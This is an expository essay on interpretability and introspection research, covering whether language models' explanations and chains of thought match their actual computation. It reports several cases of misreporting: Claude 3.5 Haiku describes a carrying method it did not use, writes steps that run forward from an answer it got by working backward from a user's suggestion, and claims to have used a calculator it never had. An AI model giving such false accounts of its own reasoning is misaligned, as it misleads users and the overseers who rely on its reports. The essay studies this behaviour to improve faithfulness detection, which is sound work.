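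To show that a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change the activations that carry it and see whether the output changes accordingly. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Single units in such a model typically respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for part of the model. The substitute has 30 million features, many of which respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas. For a given prompt, the researchers drew a graph of which features influenced which. They then suppressed or replaced the activations for those features in the original model to test predictions based on the graph.

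The researchers gave the model a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered "Austin" without writing any intermediate step. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to make "Austin" more likely. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model used a representation of the state that it had not written down.

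The graph also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. If the model had explained that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, its explanation would have been correct but incomplete, because it would have left out the direct connection.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

The same method produced the clearest case of a model misdescribing what it did. When Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, they found two paths that ran side by side:

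1. One path estimated the size of the sum. Features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92.
2. The other path fixed the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led, through a memorised table of one-digit sums, to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer.

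When the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model said that it added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens to make 9. In this method, which people learn at school, the carried 1 makes the tens digit 9 instead of 8. In the model, the estimate of 92 determined the tens digit, because 85 is too far from 92. The researchers also drew a graph for the version of the problem in this conversation and found the same features, so asking in words had not made the model switch to the school method.

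Interventions support the division into two paths. Suppressing the features for the approximate size of the numbers weakened the rest of that path but did not affect the last-digit path. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in some unexpected contexts, including a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Each volume's year is its number plus 1959, so the model could predict 1995 by addition. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

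The model was right about its premises and its conclusion but wrong about the rule, which is the third kind of mistake. Its report left out the estimate and described a step, carrying the 1, that has no counterpart in the graph, so the report was false, not just incomplete. Part of it was close to the truth, because the model did combine the 6 and the 9.

When asked how it got 95, the model listed steps it said it had taken, so its reply can't be defended as merely showing why 95 is correct. That defence would work for a reply such as "6 and 9 make 15, so the answer ends in 5". The model's reply also fails the test that Nisbett and Wilson proposed for people, because anyone who had learned to add at school could have given it without knowing anything about the model.

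Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while its method of adding developed because it produced right answers. Learning this way doesn't ensure that the explanation matches the method. One example can't show that models never detect their own states. Researchers test for that ability more directly by injecting a concept into a model's activations and asking the model about it.

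### Other ways of adding

The graph might have missed a carry, so findings from other models are a useful comparison. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) searched several open models for groups of units that each deal with one digit. They first selected units whose activations varied reliably with, for example, the two last digits. This step showed only that the digits can be decoded from those units.

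They then tested whether the models used the units. While a model was working on 347 + 231, which makes 578, they replaced the activations of the group for the last digit with those from 261 + 512, which makes 773. If the group controls only the last digit, the answer should become 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps changed the answer as expected in 51 per cent of cases for the ones, 33 per cent for the tens and 68.5 per cent for the hundreds. In the larger Llama 3 70B, the figures were 24, 15 and 33.5 per cent. The units clearly affect the answer, but selecting them by what can be decoded from them missed some of what determines each digit, especially in the larger model.

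Baeumel and colleagues mostly used sums without carries. In a further experiment on Llama 3 8B, they took the activations for the last digit from 347 + 415, which involves a carry, and inserted them while the model was computing 347 + 231. The answer tended to become 572, which has the new last digit but no carry, and much less often 582, which has both. They infer that the model handles carries somewhere else. A carry can therefore be present in a model but missing from the part a researcher examines, which is a reason for caution about the graph for 36 + 59.

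Some models do carry. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained 46 small models from scratch on addition, subtraction or both, and 29 of them made fewer than ten mistakes in a million problems. The researchers worked out a method that explained what they found inside these accurate models. The method goes from left to right and gives each pair of digits one of three values: 1 if the pair certainly produces a carry, 0 if it certainly doesn't, and U, for uncertain, if the digits add up to 9. In 46 + 59, the tens add up to 9 and get U. The ones add up to 15 and get 1, so the tens produce a carry too, and the answer is 105.

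To test this account, Quirke and colleagues kept only the 48 of 152 parts of a five-digit addition model that appear in the account, and replaced the outputs of the others with averages. The model retained 94 per cent of its accuracy, but none when they instead kept 48 parts chosen at random. They also traced where the later digits of an answer get the carry from, and found that the position of the equals sign is what they call a "depot" for the carry, not its source. A researcher who found the carry there could easily have misunderstood how the model used it.

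If one of these models could output "I carried the 1", that explanation would be much closer to the truth than Claude 3.5 Haiku's was, though it would still describe the school method in the wrong direction. The model can't produce such an explanation because its vocabulary consists of ten digits and about four arithmetical signs. All these systems give 95 for 36 + 59, so the answer alone doesn't show which description of the method is true.

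### A chain that runs forward from a number found by working backward

The explanation of 36 + 59 came after the answer, but Lindsey and colleagues also found a mismatch in a chain of thought that came before an answer. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The model can't calculate such a cosine, at least not directly. They also told the model that the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4.

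The model wrote a value for the cosine beginning with 0.8, multiplied it by 5, and got 4. According to the graph, it had found the 0.8 by dividing 4, the answer the user had suggested, by the same 5, so the written steps reverse the actual direction of the inference.

The evidence for this comes from interventions, because 0.8 alone could pass for a rough calculation of the true cosine, which is about 0.755 (in radians). When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, the model became less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the answer that the user suggested, the model consistently wrote reasoning steps that ended at the new answer. For comparison, they gave it a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, which it could calculate. It correctly found that the square root of 64 is 8 whatever the user suggested, though with some second-guessing.

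This is the fourth kind of mistake, about the direction of an inference, and it makes the text false as a report. Ana made the same mistake when she predicted an empty platform and then cited it as evidence. The chain also leaves out the user's 4, which is a premise in the step that produces the cosine. That omission alone would only make the report incomplete, and a reader who has seen the prompt could guess the missing premise.

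Corruption tests would probably not have detected the problem. If someone had changed the 0.8 to 0.6, the model might well have answered 3. Such a test measures how a step affects what comes after it, not how the model produced the step.

In another version of the problem, with no suggested answer, the model wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, so this was false however it produced its answer. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation and think the model was guessing. If so, the inference it described never took place, which is the fifth kind of mistake. The researchers add that the model may have done something their method can't detect, such as favouring digits that are common in cosines.

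The method leaves much unexplained. It gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. Their substitute model doesn't reproduce the original exactly, and the graphs include the difference as items that nobody can interpret. The substitute also copies the original's attention patterns, so it doesn't explain why the model attends to particular earlier tokens. As a result, we know that the model worked back from the user's answer but not why it attended to that answer. Lindsey and colleagues also had a clear idea of what they were looking for in these cases, which someone checking an unfamiliar chain of reasoning would not have.

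None of these results concerns the second kind of mistake, about logical form. To show that a model was wrong about the form of its inference, researchers would need to find, for example, that it used two different representations for a word that is supposed to have one meaning throughout its argument.

### Reading activations as words

Tracing a graph for every answer would be slow, so researchers have looked for more direct ways to compare activations with text. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) developed the Jacobian lens, which translates the activations at any layer into words. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. For each layer, the lens measures how small changes in activations affect the last layer at the same position in the text and later ones, and averages these effects over a large body of ordinary text. It then applies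 this average to a particular set of activations and converts the result into words as the model normally would, which gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

The lens gives high probabilities to words that the activations dispose the model to produce, whether or not it goes on to write them, so it identifies representations that the model could put into words. In the Dallas example, the lens might show "Texas" before the model answers "Austin". But being disposed to write "Texas" is different from representing that Texas was a step in one's reasoning, which would require a second-order representation.

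Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, use the lens to detect unfaithful chains. They start from existing collections of chains labelled as faithful or unfaithful, and proceed as follows:

1. Take questions for which there is a chain of each sort, and record the activations at the ends of sentences and clauses.
2. Divide each chain into phases, from beginning to end, and calculate the average difference between faithful and unfaithful chains at each layer in each phase.
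3. Use the lens to find the words that best match these differences.
4. Measure how strongly the activations for a new chain match those words, and how the match changes across layers and phases. A simple classifier then predicts the label.

Comparing faithful and unfaithful chains for the same question helps keep the question's subject matter from affecting the result. The words associated with faithful chains mostly related to the context of the problem, and increasingly to checking as the chain went on. The words associated with unfaithful chains soon had little connection to the context and related more to explaining and reporting.

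Wang and colleagues score each method by averaging its accuracy on faithful chains and its accuracy on unfaithful ones, so guessing scores 0.5. Across five question sets, their detector averaged 0.749 on a Qwen3 model's chains and 0.737 on a Llama 3.1 model's. The best of the other methods averaged 0.655 and 0.644, respectively. On the Qwen3 chains, a language model that judged only the text scored between 0.444 and 0.673, and a truncation test scored between 0.505 and 0.722. The activations evidently contain information about faithfulness that a reader of the text would miss.

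Even so, a score of 0.75 means that the detector is wrong about one chain in four, when faithful and unfaithful chains count equally. It is also trained on the labels, so it will repeat any consistent mistakes in them. Its success shows only that it can decode the label from the activations. A tendency towards words of explanation might cause a chain to be unfaithful, or might only accompany the cause. The detector classifies each chain as a whole, so a chain that only leaves out a premise and one that reverses the direction of an inference could both be classified as unfaithful.

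## Whether language models have privileged access to their own processing

Wang and colleagues' detector did better than a reader of the text because it could use the model's activations. The model computes those activations, so it might also be able to use them when it describes its reasoning. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems not to have done so when it explained how it added 36 and 59, but that is one example, and researchers have tested the ability in several other ways.

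A correct self-report is not enough to show that a language model has privileged access to its own processing. Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan reported in 2025 that a model could identify its own temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks less likely tokens, after writing a sentence. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), later work found that the model's answer followed the style of its sentence, not the temperature, so anyone who read the sentence could have made the same guess.

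### Two conditions for introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions that a test must meet before success on it can show introspection in a strong sense:

- Privileged access: the report must depend on internal states beyond what the input gives away.
- Second-order representation: the report must come from a representation of the model's own processing, with a content such as "I got this answer by guessing".

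A model can have privileged access without any second-order representation. Every layer works on activations, so everything a model writes depends on its internal states. When it judges that a film review is favourable, it uses activations that represent the review's tone, but people wouldn't normally call that introspection.

Singh and colleagues give the example of a rule that is triggered when activations get too large. Suppose their size is normally about 10 and rises to about 30 when researchers alter them. A model with a built-in rule to report an alteration whenever the size passes 20 will catch almost every one. Nobody could do this from the prompt alone, because it is the same whether or not the activations have been altered. But the rule works like the gate at the parcel depot, which swung left whenever a label ended in 0 without representing that fact. The model can report that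 its activations have been altered without anything inside it representing them as altered.

To distinguish such a rule from real monitoring, researchers could test the model with large activations that have not been altered, and with alterations that leave the activations' size unchanged. If the model reports an alteration in the first case and misses it in the second, it is responding only to size. Singh and colleagues also expect a real monitor to recognise other kinds of abnormality, and other processes to use its output, for example to make the model's answers more cautious. They offer these as signs of monitoring, not proof, because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another.

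The requirement that a model's self-report come from a second-order representation is stricter than many people need. A smoke alarm has no representation of itself, but its owner is still right to leave the house when it goes off. Similarly, a user who wants to know why a model gave an answer needs a report that depends on the real reason, whether or not a second-order representation produced the report.

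### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues tested whether a model could predict its own behaviour better than another model could. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they fine-tuned (further trained) one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour. The first model's predictions were more accurate, so it seemed to use information about itself that its behaviour did not reveal.

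The model could have got this information by simulating itself. Suppose it is asked whether it would name an animal with more than five letters if asked for an animal. It could work out internally that it would say "giraffe" and then count the letters. Another model can't do this so easily, because it might think of a different animal. But the first model has only learned something about the word "giraffe". It hasn't represented the process that produced the word, and would be no better able to explain why it didn't think of a horse. Singh and colleagues point out that Binder's team recognised that the model might be simulating itself.

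In 2025, Siyuan Song and colleagues found no sign of privileged access when they asked models about language. They compared each model's stated judgments, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, with the probabilities that models assign to sentences. If a model could consult its own probabilities, its judgments should match them better than they match another model's, but they did not. According to Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Song and others argue more broadly from such results that a model predicts other models better the more they resemble it, and that it resembles itself most. Two nearly identical models could therefore predict each other well without access to each other's activations.

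Song's result doesn't refute Binder's, because Binder's team had trained its model to predict itself. But it shows that a self-advantage doesn't always appear where one might expect it. In another paper that year, Song and colleagues proposed a stricter test, in which a self-report must be more reliable than anything an outsider could achieve with the same computation or less.

### Reporting weights learned from examples

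Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) ran the test that comes closest to the human studies of choosing a home. According to Singh and colleagues, Plunkett's team fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary people. Each person chose between options of one kind, such as refrigerators or holidays, that differed on five attributes. The researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. Someone choosing a flat might have a weight of 80 for noise, and so prefer noisy flats. The researchers trained the models on 5,000 examples of choices that followed from the weights, but never gave them the weights.

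The models learned to choose accordingly. The weights that best explained their new choices correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 and 0.87. When asked how heavily they had weighted each attribute, the models gave reports that correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Models without the training gave reports that were almost unrelated to these weights, with correlations of 0.10 and −0.01. Common sense about what people like would not have helped the models report the weights, because the weights were random.

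The models also reported their weights in separate conversations, so they couldn't infer the weights from their earlier choices. When the researchers trained them on examples of accurate reports, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75 for kinds of choices not included in that training. The training also improved reports about weights the researchers had not instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 for one model and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the other.

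Whether this is privileged access depends on what outsiders can see. An outsider could not answer the question about weights from the question alone, but could recover the weights from enough of the model's choices, as the researchers did. When Morris and colleagues tested people, they let observers see the participants' choices.

Plunkett's team raised a second objection itself. Training may have stored a description of the weights alongside the tendency to follow them. The model could then report its weights accurately by recalling this description, without monitoring any decision, much as someone might call herself impatient because she remembers being told so.

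Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for evidence on this point in the activations and weights of Qwen3 models. They trained the models only on choices, not on reports. After 1,000 training steps, the largest model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preference weights, but its reports had a correlation of only about 0.25 with its choices. After 3,000 steps, these figures were 0.92 and 0.83. Like the children who used a shortcut before they reported it, the model acted on its preferences well before it could describe them. Smaller models learned to choose about as well but never learned to report their preferences.

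Atkinson and colleagues suspected that the model had at first stored the preferences in layers too late for its reporting processes to use. They tested this by removing the newly trained weights layer by layer. The results supported their suspicion, since the preferences depended on layers five or six places earlier in the version that reported well. They then took a smaller model that couldn't report its preferences and trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, which markedly improved its reports. On Kirsh's process view, a preference in a late layer could be called explicit for the process that chooses but not for the one that reports.

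Atkinson and colleagues next made 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one reported well. For each model, they estimated how much each part of its newest weights contributed to its choices and to its reports, and compared the two patterns. A similarity of 1 would mean both tasks relied on the same parts in the same proportions. The similarity averaged 0.34 for the good reporters and 0.08 for the poor ones. Scores in the two groups overlapped, so a low score is weak evidence about an individual model. They suggest that a good reporter with a low score might be confabulating and happen to be right.

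The difference is evidence against the idea that accurate reports always come from a separate stored description, but it doesn't show that the model represents its own decisions. Suppose the model has learned that Gregor Samsa, one of the imaginary people, likes quiet washing machines. It could use this fact both to choose for him and to say how much noise matters. The report would then depend on what produced the choice, even though the model had represented only Gregor's tastes.

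### Labels taken from a model's activations

Researchers have also tested whether models can predict labels calculated from their own activations. Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) gave models sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", each labeled according to the activations it produced. After seeing many examples, the models could predict the labels for new sentences. This would be evidence of introspection if the models could not have predicted the labels in any other way.

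Singh and colleagues found that a model could predict some labels of its own activations by judging the sentence it was given, because those labels corresponded roughly to whether the sentence described something unethical. When they broke this connection by training the labelling procedure on shuffled data, the labels still depended on the activations, but the models did little better than if they had always given the more common label. For other labels, a simple classifier did at least as well as the model, even though it was given only the initial representations of the words, before the model's layers had processed them.

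They found the same problem in a test of whether models could report a conflict between what they knew and what a prompt told them. For example, a model might know that the capital of France is Paris but read evidence that it is Rome. The test's designers had measured the strength of each belief from the activations and sorted the results into three groups. Llama 3 70B identified the right group 46 per cent of the time for the belief it started with and 54 per cent for the one in the prompt. A classifier given only representations of the words "France" and "Rome", with no sign of a conflict, scored 50 and 55 per cent.

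This removes the evidence for privileged access but doesn't show that the models lack it. A model might draw on its activations even when it could have used the words. As with hints, one would need to separate the two sources and see which one the report follows.

### Injecting a concept and asking about it

Lindsey, who also led the study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, separated them by changing activations while leaving the text alone. His method, concept injection, works like this:

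1. Record a model's activations when someone asks it about a word, such as "poetry", and subtract the average for other words. The remainder roughly represents poetry.
2. Tell the model that a researcher may inject thoughts into its mind, then ask whether it detects one and what the thought is about.
3. Add the pattern for poetry to the activations at one layer while the model reads the question and answers it.
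4. Ask the same question without an injection, as a control.

A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought and named the right concept. The model also had to report the thought before it used the concept's name, since otherwise it could have noticed the word in its own text. With the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 control trials, none of the publicly released versions of Claude reported an injection.

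Lindsey tested two simpler explanations. An injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question, but the same injections did not make it say yes more often to unrelated questions. A model might also claim to detect a thought because this let it talk about the injected concept, such as poetry. To test this, he told the model it could discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and it still succeeded 18 per cent of the time.

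A model can also fail to report a concept that is affecting its output. When Lindsey injected the concept "ocean" into Claude Opus 4.1, the model once denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

Lindsey requires four things of an introspective report. It must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state it describes, this dependence must not run through text the model has already written, and the report must come from a second-order representation, meaning a representation of that state. He says he did not demonstrate the last directly, but he thinks asking a model whether it has an unexpected thought gives indirect evidence for it. This is because a pattern for poetry may make a model say "poetry", but to answer that it has an unexpected thought, the model must also register something about that pattern.

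The threshold rule shows how a model could answer correctly without representing its internal states as its own. An unusual pattern could trigger the words "I detect an injected thought", and once the model had written that the thought was about something, the same pattern could make "poetry" the most likely next word. The successful trials are good evidence that Claude's reports sometimes depend on internal states that the prompt doesn't reveal, but they don't settle whether Claude represents those states as its own.

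Singh and colleagues tested whether such reports respond specifically to injections. They added a condition in which they injected nothing, but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. When Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B could choose only between an injection and no injection, they rarely reported an injection after an ordinary prompt but often did after the obsession prompt. When the researchers added an option for manipulation through the text, Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly chose the answer that nothing had happened.

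These models were apparently responding to something unusual, whatever its source. Singh and colleagues couldn't run the control on Claude, the model Lindsey tested, so it might have done better. In another experiment, Lindsey injected a concept while several versions of Claude read an unrelated sentence. They could name the concept and also copy the sentence exactly, so they had kept the two apart, although he did not ask them where the concept came from. Anomaly detection by itself also can't explain how Claude named the right concept. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald found that the models they tested often couldn't name the right one and tended to guess common words.

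### Information that models have but do not report

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, obtained a more negative result with eight smaller models. He altered their activations while they worked on ordinary test questions, then asked them whether anything in their computation had changed. None of the eight reliably did better than chance. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1, two of the models had a pooled score of 0.5007 across 11,216 comparisons between altered and unaltered trials.

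Probes detected the alterations easily. A probe using activations from the same layer was right 95.8 per cent of the time in one model and 75 per cent in another, where chance was 50 per cent. Probes at later layers made no mistakes on the test cases. Ferrara also fine-tuned one of the models to report such alterations, and it then answered correctly in all 200 trials, so the method could have detected the ability in the other models if they had it.

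Before this training, the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, almost always said that nothing had changed. But it was less confident when Ferrara had altered its activations, and its stated confidence scored 0.647. The alteration therefore affected what the model wrote without affecting its answer.

Ferrara's results don't contradict Lindsey's, since Ferrara's models were much smaller and most of the alterations did not represent a concept that a model could name. Several models also often failed to give an answer that the scoring program could read, and counting those failures differently would have changed the main result by far more than the tiny advantage reported. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports a similar gap for a state related to pain. Researchers could inject a state that changed a model's behaviour and could train the model to name it without error, but without that training,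 its reports exceeded those in matched control trials only once, by 2.2 percentage points.

Even success at such a task may require little. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) showed a model nine numbered sentences, altered its activations for one of them, and asked which one. The final base version of OLMo 3 32B answered correctly 89.6 per cent of the time, compared with 11.1 per cent by chance. But early in training, when the model's answers were still no better than chance, a probe could already identify the altered sentence 98.3 per cent of the time. Even before training, when the weights were random, a probe identified it 37.2 per cent of the time.

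An untrained model can't introspect, so the trace that identifies the sentence must be a by-product of how such models pass information from one token to the next. A trained model may only need to learn to put this trace into words, but Rubin and colleagues did not establish that the trained model uses the same trace as the probe. The score also fell to 37.7 per cent when they altered a later layer, so the ability depends heavily on which layer is altered.

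*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion. It argues that models process information about an internal change and regulate how they express it before they answer, which it calls a functional form of metacognition. Such a process would be more elaborate than a single threshold, but by Singh and colleagues' standard, a model could regulate a signal this way without representing it as a fact about its own processing.

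### Training models to explain themselves

If models don't report their internal states reliably, developers might train them to. Belinda Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to describe their own internal features and the causes of their outputs, and concluded that models could explain themselves better than other models could explain them. Singh and colleagues reply that this is to be expected from how models are built, because a model's layers already work with its own activations, while another model would have to translate them first. The advantage is real, but it need not involve a separate process for self-examination.

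Training can also produce accurate reports that don't depend on the state they describe. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained models to report quantities such as how active a single unit was at a given word. On new text, the reports followed the actual values closely. But when the researchers replaced a unit's value, the reports often failed to change, especially for units in late layers. The models had evidently learned to estimate the value from something correlated with it, as someone might guess the temperature fairly well from the date without looking at a thermometer.

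Tang and colleagues then trained models on altered values as well as natural ones. The models' reports now tracked changes in the unit's value, and were also more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. But the models could not report on units or layers left out of the training, so they would need more training for each new quantity.

*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) studies a model's reports about what influenced its answers. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to say whether its answer would change if they removed part of the prompt, such as a hint. They took the correct explanations from the original model's behaviour and never updated them. They also penalised the model for answering differently from the original, but its behaviour still drifted a little.

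Suppose the original model answered A with a hint and B without it, but the trained model answers B both times. The claim in the training data that removing the hint changes the answer is then no longer true of the trained model. When the training data and the trained model's behaviour disagreed in this way, the model's explanations matched its current behaviour 79 per cent of the time for hints, 82 per cent for whether it judged a story differently if the user told it in the first person, and 63 per cent for whether it refused a request because of the user's stated role.

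This is surprising, because a model that had only memorised its training data would have described the original model. The model trained without the penalty for changing its behaviour did tend to match the original better. Guo and colleagues also found that when replacing activations changed the model's answer, its explanation usually changed to match, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.527 for the model trained without the penalty.

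The explanations therefore seem to depend on much of the same computation as the answers. This could still be self-simulation. When asked what it would answer without a hint, the model might compute both answers and compare them, which would use many of the same activations as answering. Guo and colleagues do not claim that the model has metacognitive awareness. But simulation would be a good way to find out whether a hint made a difference, and Ana could use it too. She could imagine a crowded platform in the snow and ask herself whether she would still expect no train.

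### Which tests concern inference

Most of these experiments don't test whether a model knows how it made an inference. A model that detects an injected thought about snow has discovered that it is thinking about snow. Ana already knows that she is thinking about snow, but she is wrong about whether that thought led her to conclude that her train was cancelled. A report that something has changed, or of which sentence the change affected, also doesn't describe how the model reached an answer.

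Plunkett's experiment comes closer, because the weights determine how much each attribute counts in a decision. But the reports describe a lasting preference rather than what happened in any one choice. A model could correctly report that price usually affects its choices most, yet fail to detect that it chose a particular option because it was listed first.

Guo and colleagues tested something like knowledge of premises. Their model had to report whether a particular part of the prompt affected its answer, but not how it used that part. Two models might both depend on a hint, one by copying the suggested answer and the other by using the hint to retrieve a relevant fact, and both would correctly report that their answer would change without it.

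Models did poorly on the most direct test of whether they know their own decision rules. Lindsey reports that Rudolf Laine and colleagues described situations in which two decision rules applied equally well and asked models to predict which they would use. All the models did only slightly better than chance, although several could predict their own outputs fairly well. These models are now old, and predicting a rule isn't the same as reporting one already used. Still, the contrast is what one would expect from self-simulation, which can produce a model's answer without revealing how the model reached it.

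One of Lindsey's experiments tested whether a model can tell if an output was its own. He asked Claude Opus 4.1 which word came to mind when it read a sentence, but inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its reply. When he asked whether it had meant to say this, the model usually replied that the word was an accident. It was more likely to reply that it had meant the word if he had injected the concept of bread into its activations while it read the sentence. Injecting a random concept, or injecting bread only after the reply, did not have this effect. So the model was using its earlier activations to judge whether the word was its own.

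But once the model had accepted the word, it made up a reason for saying "bread." Access to an earlier state had helped it determine whether it had intended the word, but not explain why it had produced it.

None of the experiments tests whether a model knows the logical form or direction of its inference. A better test would use a question that a model can answer by either of two routes, as Ana could have reasoned from the platform or from the snow. Researchers would suppress the features that one route needs, check that the answer stays the same, and ask the model what it relied on. They would then repeat this for the other route. The text would be identical both times, so a reader could only guess which route the model had taken. If the model's reports changed with the route, they would depend on how it had reached its answer, even if the mechanism connecting them were as simple as the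 gate at the depot.
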